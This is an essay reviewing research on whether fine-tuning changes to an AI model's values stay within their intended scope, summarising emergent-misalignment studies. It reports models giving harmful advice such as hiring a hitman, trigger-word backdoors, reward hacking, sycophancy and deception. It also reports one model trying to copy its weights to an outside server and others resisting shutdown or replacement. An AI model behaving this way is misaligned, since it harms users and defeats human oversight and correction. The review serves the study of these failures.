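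In reflective equilibrium, background theories are supposed to give moral principles extra support, but they can't do so if they rest on the same judgements that the principles were meant to explain. Daniels therefore required the theories and the principles to have at least partly independent grounds. By the same rule, a developer can't include a case in a revision's scope on the grounds that the model's behaviour changed there. The developer who sees the assistant giving out home addresses, and then decides that the reason for the revision was always about openness, breaks this rule.

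### Who judges the scope?

If a model revising its own values also judges what its reason covers, its judgement will depend on the values under review. An over-cautious assistant might leave out court fees because it is over-cautious about legal matters too. If fine-tuning has taught the revised model that caution is condescending, it may make the opposite mistake and decide that the reason covers nearly everything.

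The same puzzle arises for people. *Choosing for changing selves I* considers someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects parenthood to change their values. It is unclear whether they should decide by their present values or their future ones. Koch similarly argues that when a system revises the criterion by which it judges changes to itself, any verdict on that revision is relative to a criterion in use before, during or after it.

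Anthropic has run into this problem with its own models. Askell and colleagues state that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so Claude is not an independent judge of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which several models read the constitution and said whether they endorsed it, 25 times each. Mythos Preview endorsed it every time, but also pointed out every time that asking a model to evaluate the document behind its own training is circular. Sonnet 4.6 endorsed it in 48% of its responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. All the models read the same text, so the differences must come largely from the models.

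A model's approval of a scope is informative only if the model would have rejected a worse one. Developers can test this by asking it to judge several proposed scopes, including deliberately bad ones, such as one that extends the leaflet reason to requests for help finding a former partner. If the model approves that scope too, its approval of the real scope is no evidence for it. Other developers' models and people can also label the same prompts, since they are less likely to share the model's errors.

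None of this provides a neutral judge. Reflective equilibrium has faced the same complaint since Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a belief is no reason to think it credible. Its defenders reply that beliefs gain some credibility by surviving a wide range of arguments. A proposed scope can gain credibility the same way, but only if some of the scrutiny comes from judges who don't share the model's training.

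### When values become simpler

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a kind of change that is especially hard to classify as local or not. An agent systematises its values when it starts to represent them as special cases of a simpler, broader value, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Utilitarians do this when they replace many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means preserving existing values. Utilitarians get clear answers where their old intuitions gave none, but must accept some conclusions that most people reject.

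Systematising values can make them better or worse. Concern for oneself and the people nearby can grow into concern for a much wider circle. But an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise them into "gaining power over the world". Ngo considers such shifts hard to predict or detect.

The revised assistant could shift in this way. Suppose it values stating public facts, avoiding lectures and following reasonable requests, and comes to treat all three as cases of giving users what they ask for. This simpler value produces the right answers about painkillers and court fees, so reviewers who checked only those topics would see nothing wrong, but it also favours helping the stalker. The locality test works well here, because stalking requests lie outside the revision's scope and a change in how the model answers them would count as spillover.

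The test is harder to apply to moral progress. A model may systematise its values because simpler values are more coherent, and that reason applies to every value it has. If reviewers accept the reason, no change can count as spillover, but if they reject it, even a wider moral concern has to count as spillover. They could instead accept simplicity as a reason to consider a broader value, but ask for a further reason wherever that value would overturn an existing judgement. For example, someone who extends moral concern to animals can give the further reason that animals suffer too.

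Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that values acquiring resources might end up valuing only money if fine-tuning never involves any other resource. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports something similar in agents that could rewrite their own value statements while working on a programming benchmark. On a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task. Performance also converged, as the gap between the highest and lowest average final scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed. The values were written instructions rather than trained dispositions, and a programming benchmark gives agents little use for broad values. Still, self-revision need not make values broader. A value that becomes too narrow can fail the first half of the locality condition, because it no longer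 guides the model in some situations where the reason still applies.

### Is locality necessary or sufficient?

A local change can still be a bad one. Suppose an assistant comes to believe, wrongly, that people over 75 are better off without detailed diagnoses, and decides that vaguer answers would be kinder. Training changes how it answers medical questions from users who say they are over 75, and nothing else. This revision passes the locality test but wrongs those users. Locality is therefore not sufficient for legitimacy, because the test checks only whether a change fits its reason, not whether the reason is good.

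A broad change can be warranted. Suppose an assistant notices that it states guesses as confidently as well-established facts, so users can't tell which answers to rely on. This is a reason to change its answers about history, cooking, law and software alike. Training might alter its tone on almost every subject, and the revision would still pass the locality test, because the reason for it applies just as broadly.

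It is less clear whether locality is necessary. If the leaflet revision also made the assistant quicker to admit mistakes, it would fail the test, since the public availability of a dose has nothing to do with admitting mistakes. Discarding that improvement would be unreasonable, and training on good examples does sometimes bring broad gains. But nobody approved the side effect, even if it is welcome. Reviewers can fix that by treating it as a separate proposed revision, with its own reason and scope, and deciding whether to keep it.

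Strict locality may also be impossible. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is not a single piece of brain matter, concept or plan. Someone who meets an old friend may feel warmth without resuming the friendship's old patterns, because the emotion was only one part of what sustained them. Ngo similarly expects an AI's values to be entangled with the concepts it uses to understand the world. If so, almost any revision will disturb something outside its scope, and a test with no tolerance would block even the correction of serious faults. It would be better to treat a failed test as a reason to withhold approval until someone has examined the extra changes. If the effects of narrow fine-tuning usually spread, reviewers will have to examine such changes for almost every revision.

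## How far does training on a narrow harmful task spread?

Most of the evidence on how far the effects of fine-tuning spread comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on harmful examples from one topic and test it on others. Harmful examples are useful here because a well-behaved model gives almost no harmful answers before the training, so even a modest spread is easy to see. But they are an extreme case, and the effects of a well-meant change such as the leaflet revision may not spread as far.

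### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help with some code without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without comment or warning. One user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also gives everyone on the computer full access to the copy.

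The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It told one user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same training, while weaker models gave almost none.

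The 20% figure overstates how common these answers were. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour. The rate on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance was 6%, which is a fairer guide to the size of the effect.

GPT-4o trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the spread. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models did volunteer such answers, yet usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the spread was more than a loss of the habit of refusing. It also depended on the code's apparent purpose, since the same flawed code had no such effect when users had asked for it for teaching.

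Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. This is one of their most troubling results for the locality test, because a reviewer who didn't know the word could run thousands of prompts outside the scope of a revision and find no change.

### Number sequences, formats and base models

The effect can also occur without code. Betley and colleagues told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences. Numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often, but the data contained no advice, opinions or requests for harm. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to some of the eight questions, while models trained on sequences from an ordinary or a helpful assistant gave almost none.

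These answers were most common when the researchers matched the format of the training data, putting a list of numbers before each question and instructions about the form of the reply after it. Likewise, every insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when it had to answer in the form of Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected when they answered in ordinary prose.

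Reviewers who test a revision only with freely worded questions may therefore miss spillover. If the 500 leaflet answers all respond to questions of the form "What is the maximum dose of X?", some test prompts outside the scope should have the same form, such as "What is the home address of X?"

The effect does not require post-training, which teaches a model what a good assistant is like and so perhaps also what a bad one is like. Betley and colleagues also found it after fine-tuning a base model, meaning one that had been through pretraining only. The fine-tuned model replied to everything with code, so they placed each question inside a small web application for the model to complete. The base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers far more often than the one trained on secure code, and more often than a post-trained version of the same model did.

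The size of that difference is uncertain because some answers, such as a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult", are both insecure code and misaligned replies. It's hard to tell whether they show the trained task or its spread. But the result still shows that the effect can occur without post-training.

### Can training stop before the spread begins?

If a model learned its narrow task before it became misaligned, a developer could stop the training in between. Betley and colleagues looked for such a gap by testing Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, after every ten training steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40, but in their misaligned answers only from about step 40. After that, the insecure-code model kept getting better at its task while its misaligned answers became more likely. Stopping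 at step 40 would therefore have left the task only partly learned. The researchers concluded that early stopping was not a simple remedy.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reached a similar result for models trained on bad financial advice. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training examples more closely. They varied how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) rose and fell during training, but no run learned the advice equally well with meaningfully less misalignment.

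Schreiber and Goldstein reach a different conclusion about code. They fine-tuned 12 open models and saved a copy every five steps. In five of the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the final skill at writing insecure code without measurable misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 steps. "Without measurable misalignment" means that the copy did not differ significantly from a model trained on secure code over 720 answers, so a small or rare change could still have been present.

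Early stopping failed when the same researchers trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after less than 40% of the task progress, and no copy had 90% of the skill and still behaved normally. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training and the test, since many of the test questions concern harm and safety, as reckless medical advice does. Some of the measured change may therefore be what the models were directly taught, not a spread from it. The leaflet revision's examples also teach the model how to treat the people it advises, so it probably resembles the medical case more than the coding one, and early stopping may offer little protection.

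### Other narrow tasks that spread

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with many kinds of bad advice. In work that Betley and colleagues review, training on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Other teams found the effect with law, security, education, careers and car maintenance. It appeared even with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest low-rank adapter, whose matrices A and B are a single row and a single column.

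Language models generated most of these datasets, so the effect might depend on some quirk of machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues therefore used answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. Training on the most downvoted answers also made a model broadly misaligned, more so than training on the most upvoted answers to the same questions.

Narrow training can also remove a safeguard more widely than intended. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 7 billion weights to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal questions. The models began to comply in the target area but sometimes also refused less in unrelated ones. Training on safety had larger side effects than training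 on cybersecurity. This experiment is closer to the leaflet revision than insecure code is, because it resembles what a developer does to make a model less cautious about one subject. However, its measure is cruder, because some of the fall in refusals could come from requests that the model should never have refused.

In all of these experiments, researchers chose or wrote the harmful material, but reward hacking can arise without any. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that training on harmless examples of reward hacking was enough to produce emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in production reinforcement learning, which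 developers use to train their actual products. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers that it learns from, so a developer can't prevent the problem merely by screening a dataset beforehand. The same would be true of a model that generates the examples for its own revision.

### Measuring eight behaviours separately

A single rate of misaligned answers doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy. It contains 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 models to compare with the originals.

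The researchers used two safeguards to isolate the effect of the harmful answers. The first was a matched control, a second model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers. If both models change equally, the cause is the prompts or the fine-tuning process rather than the harmful answers. Twelve of the 13 datasets had such a control. The second was a filter that removed test items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, was not asked to write malware. Where a dataset directly trained sycophancy or hallucination, the researchers also excluded that behaviour from the model's overall score.

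EMERGE scores each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If r₀ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ is the rate afterwards, the score is Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀). A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model shows the behaviour every time after fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B, a model from Mistral, had a 9.7% rate of dangerous content before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this by an average of 58.1 percentage points out of a possible 90.3, so the score is 0.581 / 0.903 = 0.643.

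The formula can give similar scores to unequal changes. Ministral's score for deception is almost the same, at 0.641, but its rate of deception rose by only 27.3 points. It started at 57.8%, which left little room to rise. All but one of the models in the study have a higher score for deception than for discrimination, and high starting rates explain part of the difference.

| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Change in capability (points) |
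|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.2 |

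The harmful datasets produced an average score of 0.233, against −0.023 for the controls, so the harmful answers account for nearly all of the change. Scores by model ranged from 0.565 for Ministral to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, since the model also did worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's apparent near-perfect locality may be due to its architecture, which may have made the fine-tuning less influential than it was on the other models. In most language models, every layer uses attention, which relates each word to earlier ones. Only 16 of this model's 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 combine information across the text by a different mechanism, which the low-rank adapters did not alter.

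Their checks on sycophancy and hallucination also support this reading. After training on sycophantic answers, Qwen3.8-27B was no more sycophantic on subjects absent from the training data, and training on hallucinated answers did not make it hallucinate more on such subjects. Most of the other models changed a great deal on the same checks. The two checks used only 71 and 23 questions, and they can't show whether the model learned the behaviour within the training subjects. If it barely did, it would have little to spread to other subjects and could fail the first half of the locality condition.

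### When the usual questions show nothing

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the original eight questions. The results ranked the models much as the overall EMERGE scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). The eight behaviours tended to rise together, and a single shared pattern accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models trained on the same data.

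But the eight usual questions often did not show which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, the share of misaligned answers to these questions was 0.00 after training on insecure code, while the EMERGE score for discrimination rose by 0.18. The discrimination items describe two people from different groups and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell, so a model that picks one is relying on a stereotype. After training on wrong answers to mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers was also 0.00, but the deception score rose by 0.31.

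The insecure-code result needs some caution because this was the only dataset without a properly matched control. Its secure-code control used mostly different prompts, and Ministral scored 0.275 overall after training on that supposedly harmless code. Some of the shift in discrimination may therefore come from fine-tuning on code in general. This matters less to a reviewer applying the locality test than to a researcher studying what insecure code teaches, because an unwanted change counts as spillover whichever part of the training caused it.

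### How reliable are the rates?

The reported rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers several times, using different judge models and different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off. The share scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also object that many studies use about 50 questions or fewer, and that a common instruction to the judge begins with a worry that the model might be harmful, which could bias its scores.

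According to Domingues and colleagues, Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) found that the measured rate depended heavily on the response format, which fits the results with Python. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky unless the studies used the same questions, format and judge.

Unusual training data can also produce similar rates without containing anything harmful. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to the usual questions then counted as misaligned. Training on odd but harmless answers about animal waste and similar subjects gave 4.52%. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately harmful code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that a *harmful* lesson has spread, though it is still evidence of a change that nobody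 asked for.

EMERGE answers some of these criticisms. Across 15 combinations of cut-offs, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. For the behaviours most easily confused with a loss of ability, the size of the shift correlated only weakly with the change in capability. The judge models are a bigger weakness. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two judges' agreement with a human's labels was about 0.6 on average, but only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. Deception showed the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets, so the most striking results rest on one of the least reliable measurements. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset, and a second run could have produced different results.

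Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different random starting points. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three more did so once, so one run without misalignment does not show that a training method is safe. The effect is real, since they also reproduced it in GPT-4o.

### Does model size matter?

Early results suggested that larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found more of it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in smaller or older OpenAI models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the effect of training on insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. The two models that became misaligned in both runs have 235 billion and 671 billion weights, and the correlation for code came mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights.

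Two other studies did not find that larger models became more misaligned. Dickson tested models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and according to Schreiber and Goldstein, the larger ones were slightly less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment among models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and their most affected model had only 14 billion.

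These findings are compatible if size matters mainly for very large models, or mainly when the training data is as remote from the test questions as insecure code is. Under either explanation, a developer still couldn't assume that a small model is safe. Newer models aren't reliably worse either. The newest models in the original study were the most affected, but the two newest in EMERGE were the least affected, and architecture may explain the result for at least one of those two.

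### Beyond the training domain or beyond the reason?

All of these studies measure whether a change spreads beyond the training domain, not whether it spreads beyond the cases covered by the reason for the change. Applied to the leaflet revision, EMERGE's filter would remove all questions about health, including the twelve-year-old's, and so miss any spillover there. It would keep the question about a court's published fee and count the new answer as spread, even though the reason for the revision calls for that answer.

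Even a change in one of the eight behaviours could be warranted. The deception items pressure a model to deny something it has learned or been told is true. If the revised assistant resisted that pressure more often, its reason for giving adults public facts would explain at least some of the improvement.

The insecure-code examples are harder to classify because they contain no reason for writing insecure code. If the lesson is that security precautions aren't worth the trouble, advice to hire a hitman falls far outside its scope and counts as spillover, but the same advice is within scope if the lesson is to harm people whenever possible. The 6,000 examples fit both lessons, so we can't tell from the rates of misaligned answers how much of the change was spillover.

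The results do show that narrow training data doesn't guarantee a narrow change. A developer can't call the leaflet revision local just because all 500 examples concern medicines, or because the model still answers eight alarming questions politely. A proper test could reuse most of EMERGE's method, including the comparison with the original model and the matched controls. Reviewers would have to replace its subject labels with their own judgements about where the reason applies, and add prompts on topics such as accepting shutdown.

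## Do harmless or well-meant changes spread too?

A model that revises its own values will usually aim at something good. But the effects of harmless and well-meant training also spread, and they can be harder to spot because nothing in the examples looks wrong.

### Kinder answers, more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied the effects of making models warmer, which many developers do on purpose. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

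On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they mentioned feeling sad. A reason to be kinder isn't a reason to agree with a sad user that the Earth is flat, so the extra errors would count as spillover under the locality test. Reviewers could easily have missed them, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

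As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself probably didn't cause the warm models' higher error rates. The leaflet revision resembles the cold rewrite more than the warm one, which is mildly reassuring about the revised assistant's accuracy but doesn't show how it would treat a stalker.

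### Raising one trait and scoring the others

Hunter and colleagues looked for side effects across 24 propensities, which range from cooperation and caring about the user to narcissism and spitefulness. They raised one propensity at a time in four ways: with a system prompt asking for it, with eight example answers in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and by reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use every method on every model. After each run, they also scored the model on the other 23 propensities.

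They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as the model's score on B after they raised A, minus its score on B before. This counts any change in B as spillover, whether or not the reason for the training supports that change.

To calculate spillover, the researchers first convert each judge score s, which runs from 0 to 100, into ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)). This stretches the scale near its ends, so that a rise from 90 to 93 counts almost as much as one from 50 to 60. They then average the converted scores over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation, which measures how much the converted scores vary across questions and all versions of the model. A spillover of 1 is therefore a shift of one standard deviation, not a percentage.

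The researchers left out 24 of the 240 runs meant to raise a trait because those runs barely moved it. Fine-tuning didn't make Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron noticeably more agreeable or more caring about users, perhaps because both already scored highly. So the study can't show what some of the most obviously well-meant changes would do to those two models.

In the successful runs, the off-target traits changed on average by about a quarter as much as the target trait (median ratio 0.27). A run that raised its target trait by 2 units would typically move each of the others by about half a unit, up or down. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model, and stronger training on the target came with larger changes elsewhere. Because the average ignores direction, random measurement error inflates it, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower.

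Some changes were much larger than the average. The table lists the cases where fine-tuning for a seemingly benign trait raised a concerning one the most, averaged over the three models. Each of these increases occurred in all three models.

| Trait the training aimed at | Concerning trait that rose | Change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
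| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Compliance here means giving practical help to someone who wants to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group, much like the stalker's request in the leaflet example. Cooperation training also lowered the models' agreeableness and care for users by 0.52 each, and a reason to cooperate doesn't support any of these changes.

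Fine-tuning a model towards a bad trait and seeing which good traits changed was a poor way to find such links. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism barely changed honesty and humility. Across all pairs of traits, the correlation between the effects in the two directions was only 0.18 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

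### Drift

Some of the off-target change is unrelated to the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on answers built like the other training answers but meant to show "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, this training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The researchers also estimated this drift by averaging each trait's changes across the runs that targeted something else. When they used these averages as the forecast for every run, whatever its target, the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual spillover.

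After an average fine-tuning run, Qwen3.5-9B claimed to be sentient more often (+0.72), complied more with harmful requests (+0.56) and showed less care for the user (−0.99). The neutral runs moved all three traits in the same directions, but by less (+0.15, +0.15 and −0.34). Drift also made the assistant more like its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base model, and at 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. A plausible explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of what post-training taught.

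If the average run raised Qwen3.5-9B's compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, much of the table's 0.84 for cooperation may have little to do with cooperation. The leaflet revision could cause a similar rise even if none of its 500 answers taught the model to comply with harmful requests. That rise would still be spillover, but rewriting the answers might not remove it.

Drift can also be irregular. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals during fine-tuning that was not meant to change them. Some preferences strengthened, others weakened, and some rose sharply before falling back. The strongest initial preferences fluctuated most. A single neutral run may therefore give a misleading baseline.

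A model can also pick up traits from the writer of its training answers. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models. Its traits moved towards the writer's in two cases, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but the third result was no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the answers in the main study, so some of the spillover there may reflect Claude's traits.

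### How well can anyone forecast the spread?

If developers could forecast spillover, they would know which side effects to test for, or they could drop a risky revision before training. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to forecast the results of fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same answers | 0.71 |
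| Asking for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at its best | about 0.35 |
| The neutral fine-tunes | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

The best forecast is expensive because it requires fine-tuning another model on the same data. It may also look better than it is, since any quirk in the answers would push every model the same way. A developer can avoid training by using a system prompt to ask the current model to behave as the revision intends, then running the tests to see what else changes. This method did no better than drift, which ignores the target trait. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the test questions and scoring rules but not the results, made even less accurate forecasts, though they were better than the models' forecasts about themselves.

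The weak result for reinforcement learning means the spread depends on how a trait is taught as well as which trait it is. A developer who has tested a revision made by fine-tuning can't assume the same revision made by reinforcement learning will have the same side effects.

Nineteen of the traits tended to move in three groups, which recurred in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. In the first group, power-seeking moved with narcissism and sycophancy. In the second, caring and agreeableness moved in the opposite direction from punitiveness and spitefulness. In the third, honesty and humility moved with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

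A forecast can correlate fairly well with the results overall and still be seriously wrong about a particular trait. The forecast from human psychology predicted that cooperation training would make the models kinder, but the training made them less kind. It also predicted that training for certainty would leave agreeableness almost unchanged, but agreeableness fell by 2.2. Of the 24 traits, certainty is perhaps the closest to what the leaflet revision teaches, since both involve less hedging.

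The study has several weaknesses. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some individual figures in the first table might change if the runs were repeated. A single judge model produced all the scores. A second judge largely agreed with it on 1,200 answers (correlation 0.92), but the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human judgements. The example answers also never show one trait alone. An answer written to show cooperation may also show eagerness to please, and the model may learn that directly. This makes it hard to say what causes the spread, but it matters less for the locality test, because the leaflet answers would have the same problem.

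### Claims about what the model is

The largest figure in the first table came from training models to claim sentience, and other teams have found similar effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes an experiment from *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, though the training text mentioned none of this. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

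It is debatable how much of this is spillover. If a model were conscious, it might have a reason to care about being shut down, and that reason would cover some of the new preferences. But training a model to say it is conscious gives it no evidence that it is. Someone who approved the training as a change in wording would not have approved the new preferences.

In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026) trained the same three models to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, and then tested them in long conversations with access to tools. The GPT-4.1 version tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, which its control did not. The two open models also often gave concerning responses, but so did their controls, so the AGI claim explains little of their behaviour.

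Ishikawa and colleagues used a different control. They compared small models rewarded for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness with copies rewarded for the reverse. The expressive models were less sycophantic on questions that invite sycophancy, but did worse on a test of truthfulness. Warmth training had made models more sycophantic, so human-like manners don't all have the same side effects. Comparing opposites should cancel much of the drift the two share, but it can't show which one moved away from the original model.

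*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a contained change. Hao and Ho trained models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. They then tested whether the model would approve a maintainer's proposal to end one of the five things while keeping the rest.

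Models that identified with their weights rejected replacing them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for models that identified with the running process, but only 8 for those that identified with the goal. Resistance to ending the other four things fell more often than it rose, so the training had not made the models protective of themselves in general.

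The change was selective, but it wouldn't pass a strict locality test. Lower resistance is still a change, and models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject each of the other proposals. A statement about when something ends also doesn't give a reason to prevent it from ending. Models that identified with their weights were also more willing to be copied. They approved making a copy of themselves 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the originals, although the copy would not have improved the work.

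### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

A claim about what a model is at least relates to how it views shutdown. Other training data has no such connection to the behavior it changes. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century. This inference is oddly reasonable, since someone who uses those names without comment might well be living then. But a developer who wanted old bird names, perhaps for a historical archive, would have had no reason to want the model to behave as though it lived in that century.

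Accidental patterns in the data also cause unwanted behaviour in ordinary post-training. Developers assemble the data from many separate sets, each with its own purpose, and a model can learn whatever happens to distinguish one set from the others. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, an open model, to its published training data. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses were in a single set of coding problems. The 220 examples about the model's own identity, out of 940,000 in total, were enough to make it sometimes claim that its developer had built other companies' models.

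One of their cases had a plainly well-meant aim, which was to teach Tülu 3 to challenge users' mistaken assumptions. It was trained on about 11,000 examples, and about 250 of them rejected false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. After training, the model denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. A reason to correct false claims isn't a reason to deny true ones, so this is spillover even though the question looks just like the training examples.

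Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new versions on different mixtures of data. The false denials decreased when they removed some of the 250 examples, and also when they added examples in which the model accepted a true claim. All the versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This suggests that the leaflet revision should include some similar-looking questions that the reason doesn't cover, such as a request for a private address, paired with the refusals the assistant should still give.

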